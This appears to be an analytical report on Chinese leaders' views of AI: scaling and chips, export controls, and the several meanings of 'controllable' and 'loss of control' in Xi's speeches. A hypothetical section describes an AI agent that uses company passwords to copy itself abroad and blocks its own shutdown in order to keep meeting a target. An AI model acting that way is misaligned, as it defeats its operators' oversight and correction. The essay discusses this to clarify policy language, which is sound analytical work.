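Specialists who commented at the time also wrote mostly about dependence. Sinocism called the passage bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. In DigiChina's forum, the writer Kevin Neville linked Xi's language on self-reliance to American chip controls and to a wider fear of technology splitting into rival systems. He thought China, like other governments, was trying to limit its exposure to risks it could not escape. Paul Triolo's view that the leaders feared falling behind in AI comes closest to the other reading.

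The two readings overlap, however. Xi would not worry about depending on foreigners for chips unless he believed that AI needed good ones. He also specified *high-end* chips, although many of the uses the leaders like to list, such as scheduling cranes in a port, could run on older ones. But the readout doesn't show that he holds the stronger belief behind scaling, that each large increase in computing power will bring a fairly predictable gain in ability. A car maker needs steel but doesn't expect ten times as much of it to make a better car, and Xi's remarks would fit that view of chips just as well.

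### The new system for mobilizing resources nationwide

Xi wanted China to rely on its 新型举国体制, which official translators usually render as the "new system for mobilizing resources nationwide". The state used the older version, without the word "new", to build China's first atomic bomb by picking a goal and directing people, factories and money towards it. If Xi intended the same for AI models, it would be strong evidence that he believed in scaling, since a state could buy hundreds of thousands of chips and let one laboratory use them.

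Kristy Loke explained in DigiChina's forum that the new version combines strong organisational and material support from the government with an acceptance that the market, not the government, can deliver breakthroughs in core technology. The phrase describes a way of organising work, not a fund with a budget. Under it, a chip company might get a tax cut, a government order or a loan, but would still have to design the chip and find other customers.

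In the readout, Xi told officials to concentrate resources in only one passage, the one on chips and basic software. The policy tools he listed later, including taxes, procurement and finance, are for AI in general, and the readout gives no amounts for them. He did not call for a national training cluster, a state-built model or a chosen champion among the model developers. This matches the policy of widening access to computing power and data that Loke saw after ChatGPT's release.

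Wide access to computing power helps universities and small companies, and it makes AI cheaper to adopt. A government that wanted the most capable model as soon as possible would instead give as many chips as it could to the two or three best laboratories and let everybody else wait.

### Xi's July 2025 warning to the provinces

Provincial leaders reacted quickly to the April session. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes how officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong called special meetings to show their agreement with Xi, and how Zhejiang's Party secretary promised to "build a new computing power system". Many provinces already had plans to expand computing power. Guizhou's government work report for 2024 set a target of 200,000 AI chips, and Anhui, Shandong, Sichuan and Tianjin also planned expansions that year.

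Less than three months after the session, at a July 2025 conference on urban policy in Beijing, Xi complained that whenever officials launched new projects, they named "the same few things: artificial intelligence, computing power, new-energy vehicles". He asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025) took the quotations from the front page of the *People's Daily* of 17 July and called such blunt, colloquial criticism unusual, because state media typically publish Xi's more formal comments.

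The *People's Daily* put the remark on its front page, which it would hardly have done without approval. But Sinocism pointed out that the remark was not in the official readout of the conference. It is also missing from the version of the speech that *Qiushi* published in January 2026, which Sinocism's *Qiushi 《求是》 2026/02* (2026) translates. In that version, Xi tells cities to build on their own resources and avoid "homogeneous competition" (同质化竞争), without naming AI or computing power. The remark therefore carries less weight as an instruction to officials than a sentence in a readout would, but it may be better evidence of what Xi thinks, since it sounds less like the work of a drafting team.

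Concern about waste explains Xi's question much better than a view that China was building more computing power than it needed. Taken alone, the question could suggest that view, which would be hard to reconcile with a strong belief in scaling. But Xi named electric vehicles alongside computing power, and the car industry was using less than half of its production capacity, according to Free Malaysia Today. In energy storage, the targets of 26 provinces added up to more than double the national one. Prices and company profits were falling, and the day before the article appeared, a State Council meeting under Premier Li Qiang promised to rein in "irrational competition" among makers of electric vehicles. Xi had warned local governments against "industry bubbles" as early as March 2024.

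He was also asking about every *province*, not about how much computing power China as a whole should have. Someone who believed firmly in scaling could have made the same complaint. Training a large model takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so China would be better off with a few very large data centres than with a modest one in each of 31 provinces. Coordinating where data centres go, as the Five-Year Plan calls for, would correct this problem.

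Xi again criticized wasteful competition in December 2025, at the annual conference on economic policy. According to Xinhua's summary of the speech, he wanted officials to extend AI Plus and to crack down on "involution-style" (内卷式) competition, meaning rivalry that exhausts everyone without benefiting anyone. He evidently saw no conflict between the two. These remarks don't suggest that he had begun to doubt the value of computing power, but they don't show that he believed in scaling either.

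### Chips and export controls in 2026

Beijing would respond differently to an offer of foreign chips under the two readings of the chips sentence. If the leaders mainly feared dependence, they would turn away foreign chips, or at least discourage companies from buying them, to guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market. If they believed that computing power decides who leads in AI, they would buy whatever they could get and worry about dependence later.

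Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, puts Chinese suppliers' share of China's market for AI servers at 41 percent in 2025. Nvidia's share had fallen from roughly 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent. A policy of self-reliance would aim for this shift, but American export controls would have pushed buyers in the same direction whatever Xi wanted. Market shares also don't measure the total number of chips China installed, which is what matters for scaling.

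In 2026 Washington first loosened its chip export controls and then tightened them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains how President Trump and Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, arranged for H200 chips bound for China to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

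This ended in November. On the 16th, the Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) says the aim was to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Without such a rule, a company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in Singapore, for example. A day later, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping its US-approved chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The halt put the future of the licensing arrangement in doubt.

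Nvidia sold H200s in China while the arrangement lasted, so Beijing did not keep them all out. This counts against the idea that the leaders put self-reliance above everything else. They seem to have tolerated some foreign chips while they waited for better Chinese ones, as a government that wanted both computing power and self-reliance would. But Washington and Nvidia, not Beijing, ended the sales, so the episode does not show how many American chips Beijing would have let in.

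The American policy also makes Xi's beliefs harder to infer. Supporters of the controls wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power to preserve the American lead, a policy based on a belief in scaling. Once Washington acts on that belief, any Chinese leader has good reason to want domestic chips, whether or not he shares it. Sinocism predicted in April 2025 that the two countries would keep building separate AI systems however much the United States relaxed its controls. After November 2026, Beijing has less reason than ever to rely on American suppliers.

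### No known text on scaling laws

Scaling laws are measured relationships that predict how much a model will improve when its developers increase its size, its training data and the computing power they use. Xi did not mention them in the April 2025 readout, nor did he mention model size, training costs, or the electricity and number of chips that the largest data centres need. No other published text by China's leaders is known to discuss scaling laws, but one may turn up, because many of Xi's speeches come out late or only in part.

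Because Xi doesn't mention scaling laws, anyone who attributes a view on scaling to him is inferring it from his remarks about chips. He may still have heard of scaling laws. Zheng Nanning could have explained them in his lecture that afternoon, and few heads of government anywhere discuss them in public.

Official media have gone further than the leaders. Within three weeks of the study session, China Daily (2025) called computing power the backbone of AI development and a "battleground for global technological supremacy". The article was a feature on a technology fair, so it is weak evidence of Xi's opinion, but it shows that a state newspaper could print the idea.

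At the January 2026 study session on industries of the future, Xi instead called for "comparative advantages" and "steady progress", according to the title of CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026). China's advantage does not lie in computing power, so this suggests a focus on data, factories and uses for AI. But the session covered many industries, and "steady progress" is standard Party language for the whole economy.

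Two short lists come closest to an official view of what drives AI. In 2018 Xi named supercomputing as one of five things moving AI forward. The Central Committee's recommendations of October 2025 listed computing power, algorithms and data as the things AI needs more of. That second list is right, but it doesn't rank the three, so an official with a budget for AI couldn't tell from it whether to buy chips or hire researchers.

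## What Xi means by control and loss of control

Xi Jinping has asked for "controllable" AI since 2018, but his first known remark about "loss of control" (失控) of AI dates from July 2026. A foreign AI researcher would probably take the phrase to mean a system that escapes its operators. Xi may have meant that, or something broader and more familiar to Chinese officials, who use "control" in at least four senses.

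### Four meanings of "controllable"

The Chinese word 可控 means "controllable" but does not specify who controls what. In the DigiChina forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean human control of a machine.

The easiest sense of "control" to document is independence from foreign technology. In a May 2021 speech to the national science academies, Xi (2021) listed making key core technologies 自主可控 ("autonomously controllable") among the Party's efforts. The term means free from reliance on foreign suppliers, and he applied it to AI in April 2025. A Chinese model running on Huawei chips would count as controllable in this sense regardless of how it behaved.

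The chair's statement of the July 2026 World AI Conference, which People's Daily Online carries beside Xi's speech, uses "controllable" in the cybersecurity sense. It calls for data to be 可管、可控、可追溯, "manageable, controllable and traceable". A hospital, for example, should know where its patient records are, decide who may copy them, and be able to find out afterwards who did.

The best passage on political control comes from January 2026, when Xi told the Politburo to uphold and strengthen the Party centre's "centralised and unified leadership" (集中统一领导) over future industries, according to the text in *Qiushi*. He wanted to stop agencies from issuing conflicting orders. The passage does not contain the word 可控 ("controllable"). Control in this sense concerns who directs the officials and companies that develop a technology, regardless of what the technology itself does.

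The clearest passage on human command is Xi's demand in July 2026 that AI remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). It is the only one of the four passages that concerns the relationship between people and AI.

The standard phrase, "safe, reliable and controllable", could have any of these meanings. A power company trying to comply might buy domestic software, restrict access to its data, follow the Party's instructions and fit its AI with an off switch, and it could defend each step as making its AI controllable.

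### "Loss of control" in January 2026

The Politburo's study session of 30 January 2026 was about "future industries". In his speech there, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), Xi named quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and only one kind of AI, embodied AI.

In the last of his five points, Xi asked officials to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He also wanted them to prepare for "new types of risk", and gave three examples: 技术失控 (technology getting out of control), ethical lapses and the misuse of data. The first example would cover an engineered microbe that spreads beyond the factory or a brain implant that malfunctions, as well as a humanoid robot that injures people.

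In June, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website understood the remark just as broadly, naming AI, gene editing and brain-computer interfaces as fields that needed better governance. The commentator warned that these industries could otherwise become disorderly, and said regulators should set firm limits but also allow "trial and error". This makes 技术失控 sound more like technology outpacing government regulation than a machine escaping.

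Outsiders did not learn of the phrase for four months, until *Qiushi* (2026) printed the speech on 1 June. That version has about 2,000 Chinese characters, roughly twice the length of Xi's remarks in Xinhua's readout. The readout, which CSIS translates, contains only an instruction to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险) and leaves out the systems for monitoring, warning and response. The readout of the April 2025 session on AI does not contain 失控 either, but Xi may well have used the word that day, so Arcesati is right to call the July 2026 mention only the first *known* one about AI.

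The full text also shows that Xi worries about officials' knowledge of technology. He reminded the Politburo that leaders who did not follow technological trends would be like blind men feeling an elephant. He said he had made the same point before, so he apparently thought officials still needed to hear it. The readout reduced the warning to a routine instruction to study science. The remark does not show how well Xi understands the technology.

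### The science conference of 8 July

Xi did not use the word 失控 in his next major speech on technology, to a joint meeting of the two national academies and the China Association for Science and Technology. The last of his six points was about ethics and safety. According to Xinhua's full text, he said the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly apparent. He asked for better risk assessment, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for stronger protection of key sites and facilities. He named AI and the life sciences as fields that needed clear ethical standards.

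Xi had said some of this before. In a May 2021 speech to the academies, excerpted in a collection of his remarks on the Party-building website Dangjian, he called technology a possible source of risk and asked officials to anticipate conflicts of rules, social risks and ethical challenges. He repeated the phrases "conflicts of rules" and "ethical challenges" in 2026. The 2021 excerpt does not mention monitoring or emergency response.

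The collection also includes a video message from November 2024, in which Xi said that AI and other new technologies brought risks that were "hard to foresee" (难以预知). Such risks differ from a conflict of rules, which a lawyer can usually foresee. But Xi's language did not become steadily more alarmed. He spoke of technology getting out of control in January 2026, but did not mention it later to an audience of scientists, who would have been well placed to understand the concern.

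### The Shanghai speech in Chinese and English

On 17 July Xi appeared in person at the World AI Conference for the first time. Arcesati points out that his richest remarks on AI had previously come from study sessions. This time official media published his full speech the same day in Chinese and in English, with the English version titled *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026). Some differences between the versions may only be meant to make the English read smoothly, but several change the meaning.

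| Chinese | Official English | Closer translation |
|---|---|---|
| 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？ | "How to get along with thinking machines?" | When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them? |
| 当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？ | "How to tackle ethical challenges by technologies through adaptive governance?" | When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up? |
| 人工智能引发的各类内生和衍生风险 | "inherent and secondary risks that AI may trigger" | The various inherent and derivative risks that AI causes |
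| 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" | Safe (or secure), reliable and controllable |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | The more we must improve, in good time, measures against loss of control |

The most striking line in the speech is Xi's question about thinking machines. The official English refers to such machines as if they already exist. The Chinese describes machines beginning to think, without specifying whether they have begun. Sinocism's translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), preserves this ambiguity. Arcesati connects the line with a long-standing vision among China's leaders of people working alongside machine intelligence. Xi did not answer the question, and a few minutes later he called AI a "trusted tool", which fits poorly with the idea that people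 have to learn to get along with it.

Xi then asked how to ensure 安全 when algorithms take part in decisions. The official translators rendered the word as "security" and Sinocism as "safety". Two days later, a Xinhua commentary repeated the two questions but put "think autonomously" in quotation marks and changed "decisions" to "public decisions". It then listed as dangers biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of data. Software that wrongly refuses benefits to people from one district would belong on this list, even though its operators would fully control it.

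In the question about ethics, Xi acknowledged that governance might fall behind. The translators replaced "keep up" with "adaptive governance", which makes the question sound as if it already contains the answer.

Risk was the second of the speech's four main points. In Chinese, Xi referred to risks that AI causes, and the translators added "may". They also translated 衍生 as "secondary", which can suggest that these risks matter less, but the Chinese word only means that the risks derive from something else. Later in the speech, the translators used both "safe" and "secure" for 安全 and dropped "reliable" from the standing formula. Reliability, the most technical part of the formula, means that a system consistently does what it should.

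The English version is firmer in one place. Xi asked countries to "promote the building of" (推动构建) laws and systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which the English version renders as "put in place". Xi had asked for the same three systems in April 2025. The Fourth Plenum's recommendations left them out that October, but they returned in January and July 2026, so the leaders had probably not dropped the idea.

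In July Xi also gave the systems a clearer purpose. His sentence asks for protection against abuse and malicious use, which concern what people do with AI rather than whether AI obeys them, and ends with the demand that AI always remain under human control. That evening state television used the words about human control as the headline of a short clip. The text with the clip does not include his later sentence about loss of control, so human control was the idea the broadcaster wanted its audience to remember.

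The word 失控 (loss of control) comes near the end, in a sentence with the form "the more X, the more Y" (越……越): the faster AI advances, the more important it is to set the right direction, get the degree of regulation right, and improve measures against loss of control in good time. The translators wrote "with AI advancing at a staggering speed", which weakens the link between progress and danger by making AI's speed a background detail. They also replaced "in good time" (及时) with "constantly", which makes the measures sound like maintenance and loses the implication that the danger could arrive before they are ready.

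The Chinese sentence may be the closest Xi has come in public to the view that AI becomes harder to control as it improves. But 失控 has no subject, so it could refer to an AI system escaping its operators or, as in January, to AI development as a whole getting ahead of the authorities. Foreign specialists will probably find the English more definite, because "loss of control" is their established term for the first meaning.

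### Whether Xi fears AI with goals of its own

Many AI safety researchers worry about misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train an advanced model by rewarding certain results rather than by writing its goals into code, so it may learn to pursue something that earned the reward but isn't what they intended. If a capable system has such a goal, resisting correction could help it reach that goal, because people who correct it or switch it off would stop it from doing so.

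This differs from unpredictability. A lorry can be out of control because its brakes have failed, without any attempt to hide the fault. Xi compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, which suggests a similar kind of trouble, since a horse that bolts has usually taken fright.

Xi did not mention goals, deception or resistance in July, but he did distinguish between inherent and derivative risks. This is Arcesati's best evidence that he might be concerned about flaws in the models themselves. She thinks it could indicate a growing worry that AI systems will behave unpredictably. The distinction is also more specific than Xi's reported remarks of April 2025, which referred to "unprecedented" risks without dividing them into kinds. It partly meets the test of distinguishing between kinds of risk, though Xi gave no example of either.

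The conference chair's statement comes closest to a definition. In a paragraph on AI agents, it calls for improving the agents' "inherent safety" (内生安全) and dealing with the "derivative risks" of using them. Inherent risks are therefore probably those that arise inside the system, such as an agent misunderstanding its instructions, and derivative risks those that arise from its use, such as clerks losing their jobs to agents.

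Xinhua's commentators also try to explain the phrase "inherent and derivative risks", but less helpfully. They give technology ethics, data security and systems of regulation as examples, without saying which are inherent and which are derivative. The chair's statement lists the same three items in an almost identical sentence but calls them "problems". The reporters seem to have taken that sentence and inserted Xi's phrase, so their list is poor evidence of what he meant.

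In the July speech, Xi also wanted people to use humanity's common values to "shape the values of AI" (塑造人工智能的价值观). This line comes under his third point, on protecting the diversity of civilisations, though its wording is even closer to how some alignment researchers describe their work. The worry there is that AI will erode national cultures. A model that gave every user in Cairo an American view of family life would fail by this standard, even if it always followed instructions.

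Xi's drafters could have used stronger language. A report by Fudan University, a leading Chinese university, for a forum at the same conference has "age of superintelligence" (超级智能时代) in its title. The term was evidently not taboo, but Xi's speech does not contain it.

Arcesati concludes that it is not clear from the speech or other signals that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about alignment. She points to an essay published the day before in the Party's theory journal, which suggests a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. On that view, a judge who signs whatever verdict the software proposes has lost control, even if the software follows its instructions exactly.

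Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw more of a change, and in the same forum called Xi's two July speeches a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She argued that leaders used to put safety at the bottom of their remarks or mention it in passing, and that Xi had now given it a prominent place. When Chinese models were far behind, decision-makers had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate applications. That view became harder to maintain as the models approached the frontier.

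The order of Xi's points supports her only for 17 July, when risk came second of four. It came last of six on 8 July and last of five in January. Xi gave AI risk more prominence when addressing foreign dignitaries at a meeting about global governance, where they would expect to hear about it, than when telling Chinese scientists and the Politburo what to do.

Lu suggests that a country that wants to lead on AI has to show that it shares other countries' concerns, which would be a reason for the shift whatever Xi fears. More than 200 researchers and former heads of state had signed a call for "red lines" on AI the year before. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Her reading and Arcesati's can both be right, because Lu mainly describes how Xi wants China to appear, while Arcesati asks what he fears.

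Xi spoke about AI in both of his speeches at the BRICS summit in New Delhi that September, a good opportunity to impress other governments with his concern about AI safety if he wanted to. Xinhua's account covers open-source models, joint work on large language models and training courses, but has nothing about loss of control or human control. It is only a summary, and the January session shows what summaries can omit. Still, the July warning does not seem to have become a regular part of what Xi tells foreign leaders.

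The July speech is good evidence that the leadership's drafters consider loss of control of AI serious enough for Xi to mention in public. It is weak evidence that they expect AI to resist its makers, because everything Xi said is also consistent with worrying only about faulty machines and overstretched regulators.

### An AI agent that evades shutdown

Suppose a Chinese delivery company lets an AI agent run its servers and tells it to keep late deliveries below 1 percent. The engineers decide to replace the agent and schedule a shutdown. The agent works out that it can't meet its target after it is shut down. It uses the company's passwords to copy itself to rented machines in another country, then blocks the shutdown command. No hacker is involved, and nobody told the agent to do this.

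The agent could still be "controllable" in the sense of 自主可控 if a Chinese company built the model and it runs on Chinese chips. It also might not have weakened the Party's authority over the delivery company. Data security rules might apply, since company files have gone abroad without permission, but the officials who enforce them would probably start looking for a human thief. Xi's words about abuse and malicious use don't fit, because they are about people misusing AI.

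"Always under human control" fits best. The agent has violated it by the time it blocks the command. But the phrase doesn't specify which human must have control. If a criminal stole the agent and it did everything he asked, it would still be under human control.

失控 ("loss of control") also fits the evading agent, but it would equally describe an agent with a bug that orders delivery vans until the company's account is empty. Engineers can stop the buggy agent by switching it off, but the evading agent has learned to prevent that. To guard against evasion, they would have to test beforehand whether the agent resists being stopped, and keep the off switch somewhere it cannot reach. An official who knew only that he should prevent "loss of control" could reasonably spend his whole budget on ordinary bugs.

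The case also fits Xi's "inherent" risks, because it stems from how the agent learned to pursue its target. The parcels that go astray afterwards would be a derivative harm. His monitoring and early-warning systems would help if someone had decided in advance that an agent copying its own files should trigger an alarm. Emergency response would be harder, because Chinese officials have no authority over the rented machines abroad.

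The chair's statement is more useful here than anything in Xi's speech. It calls for clear limits on what agents may decide and do, and for ways to trace their actions. If the company's systems had blocked the agent from renting servers without a manager's approval, it would not have got far. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended smaller forums at the conference, describes a related question of whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers throughout their working lives so that somebody can monitor them. Such a number would help to find a missing robot but would be much less useful against software that can copy itself.

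### Open models and tighter rules

In Shanghai, Xi also asked countries to encourage open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China found this notable because people had begun to doubt that Chinese companies could keep releasing their models openly. The rising cost of training tempts companies to charge for access, and more powerful models are more dangerous to release. Schaefer concluded that Xi was not ready to give up open source, since its popularity gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Xi's proposal in September for a BRICS open-source AI zone suggests she was right.

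Open release makes it hard to keep AI always under human control. Once a company has published a model's weights, anybody can run a copy, strip out its safety training and connect it to other software. The company can't monitor the copies or recall them, and nobody is in charge of them all, though each may have a human in charge of it. Xi put open source in his first point and human control in his second, and did not discuss how they fit together. The chair's statement adds only that countries should encourage open source "in a responsible way".

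Perhaps the drafters did not see the models themselves as the danger, or considered today's models safe enough and the commercial gain worth the risk. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict access to its open models, and says it is unclear whether the reason is concern about alignment or about technology and know-how leaking abroad. The form of any restrictions would help show which. A misaligned model is as dangerous in China as abroad, so limits that applied only to foreigners would suggest that the government was protecting Chinese technology.

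Schaefer expects Xi's speech to lead to tighter regulation, most likely more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Developers cannot recall an open model once they have released it. If Chinese regulators start to test before release whether a model will copy itself or resist being switched off, it will be much easier to believe that Xi meant by 失控 what AI safety researchers mean by loss of control.

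## What other senior officials and the Party press say about AI risk

Other senior officials and the Party's journals have named several dangers of AI that Xi Jinping leaves vague. The dangers they name depend a good deal on the audience. Senior officials mostly talk to foreigners about cooperation and common security. Articles for Chinese readers are blunter and cover American models that could attack China's networks and, since November 2026, AI that might threaten human survival.

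### Ding Xuexiang's remarks to foreigners

Ding Xuexiang sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, so his remarks on AI carry more weight than a minister's. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he said of AI that a driver cannot step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes are under control. He also warned that disorderly competition between countries would turn AI into a "grey rhino", a big danger that people see coming but neglect.

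In Ding's comparison, good brakes let the driver go faster, so the remark was not a call to slow down. Xi later made a similar comparison, wanting AI to run like a horse, both fast and steadily. Ding did not specify what the brakes are. They could include a company's off switch or a government's power to ban a product or censor a chatbot.

His warning about disorderly competition is more specific because he names a cause of risk. Developers racing one another have less time to test their models. The warning was also convenient for China. It was partly a complaint about the United States, which was restricting China's access to AI chips at the time.

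Ding was vaguer in October 2026, when he met members of the Tsinghua University business school's advisory board, which Tim Cook chairs. According to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), he called AI a "future-shaping technology" that people need to develop, apply and govern. He invited the board to support the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new Shanghai-based body that China promotes, for the sake of shared prosperity and common security. Xinhua's summary mentions no specific risks. But it is only a few paragraphs long, and a vice premier who wants foreign executives to stay in the Chinese market has little reason to frighten them.

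The table sets these remarks beside those of two lower-ranking officials in September 2026.

| Speaker and rank | Setting | Risk named |
|---|---|---|
| Ding Xuexiang, Politburo Standing Committee | Davos, January 2025 | Speed without brakes; disorderly competition between countries |
| Ding Xuexiang | Meeting with foreign executives and scholars, Beijing, October 2026 | None in particular |
| Sun Lei, deputy permanent representative to the United Nations | Appeal to other governments, September 2026 | Strategic miscalculation and an arms race in military AI |
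| Chen Yixin, minister of state security | Essay in a government outlet, September 2026 | Six risks, including threats to the political regime |

### Chen Yixin's warning about American models

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, and sits on the Central Committee but not the Politburo. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that his 13 September essay named six principal risks, including one to the security of the political regime.

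Thorbecke (2026) reports in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen put social stability first, worrying about deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to change how a whole population thinks. He put cyber threats second, because AI could make it much easier to harvest sensitive and personal information. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), he also warned that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could put China's most important information systems in serious danger. He called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security.

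Chen does better than Xi on the first of the four tests set out earlier, which is whether the speaker names the relevant technology. An official who read Chen's essay would know which models to worry about and what they might do.

His fear is also realistic. Earlier that month the Californian security company Calif published a simulation of a major breach of WeChat, the app that most people in China use for messages, payments and much else. Thorbecke thinks Chen's two main concerns could both arise in such a breach. An attacker who took over people's accounts could steal their data and then use the accounts to send their friends fake videos. WeChat's owner, Tencent, has since mitigated the risk.

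In all these cases somebody uses AI to harm China. Chen's essay does not mention human extinction, and Thorbecke concludes that Beijing worries less about rogue AI agents than about people using AI to tear society apart. That fairly describes Chen's priorities, but his essay is weaker evidence about Beijing as a whole. A minister of state security will naturally list the threats his ministry exists to counter, just as the head of the internet regulator listed those his own agency handles when he explained the Third Plenum's decision in 2024.

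A day earlier, the Straits Times report had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the Chinese authorities take the risk of advanced AI escaping human oversight seriously enough to plan for it. It relied mainly on Xi's July speech and documents from the internet regulator. Both accounts can be right, because different parts of the government deal with different risks, and no published text ranks those risks for the government as a whole.

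### Extinction warnings in the Chinese press

On 10 September, just before Chen's essay came out, the state news site Guangming Online carried a Global Times report under a headline about a "doomsday warning". The report, which Cowhig (2026) translates, described how three Anthropic researchers had warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within this decade.

The Global Times also attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. The state newspaper thus told its readers about the danger but rejected Anthropic's proposed remedy. China's best models were several months behind the American ones, and a slowdown that applied equally to both countries could preserve that gap. A Chinese official could therefore believe that AI may escape human control and still suspect the motives of an American company that asks everyone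 to slow down.

The *People's Daily* had earlier printed a much more sympathetic discussion of slowing down. Early in 2026, it published an interview about superintelligence by its commentator Peng Fei with Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (人民日报, 2026). Zeng thought the current method of using human feedback to teach models which answers are acceptable would probably not work on a superintelligent system. He also thought such a system might be self-aware, and that it would be safer if it developed its own empathy and moral intuitions than if people merely imposed rules on it.

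Zeng wanted an effective international body to coordinate AI governance, and preferred to "slow the pace slightly" rather than lead humanity into irreversible danger. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), has "Better slow than sorry" in its title, but carries a note above it that the views are not necessarily China Daily's. The interview shows that the Party's main newspaper allows a respected scientist to say such things, but it is not evidence that the Party's leaders agree with him.

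### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Xi discussed AI with President Trump on 19 November 2026, at a summit of Asia-Pacific governments in Shenzhen. The American side gave most of the public details. According to jacquesthibs, Trump announced the next day that the two men had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Trump could have meant anything from a hotline to limits on what models may do.

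Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the major achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him at greater length. Using "SI" (super intelligence), the Trump administration's term for AI, Bessent said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

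These are two different rules. Suppose a warship has a system that can shoot down incoming missiles without an order. Under Bessent's first rule, a person would have to take part in each decision to fire. Under his second, the system could fire by itself as long as shooting down one missile did not count as a major military action. "Involved" is weaker than "in control", because an officer with two seconds to approve whatever the computer proposes is involved in the decision but hardly controls it.

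jacquesthibs points out that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. An American minister's description on television is therefore the most precise account so far of what Xi agreed to.

Bessent's account is still plausible, because the idea was not new to Beijing. In July Xi had asked that AI always remain under human control, and in September Sun Lei had urged caution about military AI. Agreeing in principle would also have placed few limits on Xi. He can keep equipping the armed forces with more "unmanned intelligent" technology, as he told the Politburo to do in July, and still require an officer to approve its use.

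Two years earlier, Xi and President Biden reached a narrower but firmer agreement. At their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published summaries. The agreement covered only that decision, but it required human control rather than involvement. The two leaders also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, which is a weak commitment.

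Bessent's version would extend the principle from nuclear weapons to all military decisions. This would be a large step if Beijing confirmed it in writing, but it would also be harder to check. Neither government can easily inspect the other's nuclear command system, and finding out how thousands of drones choose their targets would be harder still.

Both agreements address the danger that an army will hand a decision to a machine that is faulty or acts too quickly. They would do little about an AI agent that had escaped its operators, because nobody would have given that agent a decision to make. Xi's willingness to agree to either is therefore weak evidence that he worries about AI with goals of its own.

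### Why *Qiushi* articles carry different weight

*Qiushi* is the Central Committee's journal, but the articles it publishes don't all carry the same authority. Xi's speeches there carry his own authority, and articles signed by the journal's editorial department often explain them. Officials, scholars and writers using pen names write most of the rest, with the editors' approval. The website also runs its own commentaries and reposts articles from other outlets, so a text on the site may never have appeared in the journal.

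The 2026 texts in the table are listed roughly from most to least authoritative. Below the first row, the order is inferred from each text's byline and where it appeared.

| Kind of text | Example | Main concern about AI or technology |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by Xi | On future industries, printed in June | Technology getting out of control |
| Essay in the journal under a pen name | "Wen Ping", July | People giving up their own judgement |
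| Website commentator | On Xi's Shanghai speech, 19 July | Biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data |
| Signed website commentary | "Zhong Yan", 24 July | AI agents breaking out of their limits |
| Article reposted from the *People's Daily* | Zhang Hongshi, 1 December | Loss of control, as one risk among many |
| Scholar's essay in a sister journal | Yang Jianlei, June | Mistaken beliefs about what AI is |

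### The July essay on human judgement

*Qiushi* dates the essay by "Wen Ping" 15 July 2026, two days before Xi spoke in Shanghai. The essay appeared in the year's 14th issue under the title *让技术永远成为人的工具*. The last line of Sinocism's translation renders this phrase as "letting technology forever remain a tool of humans".

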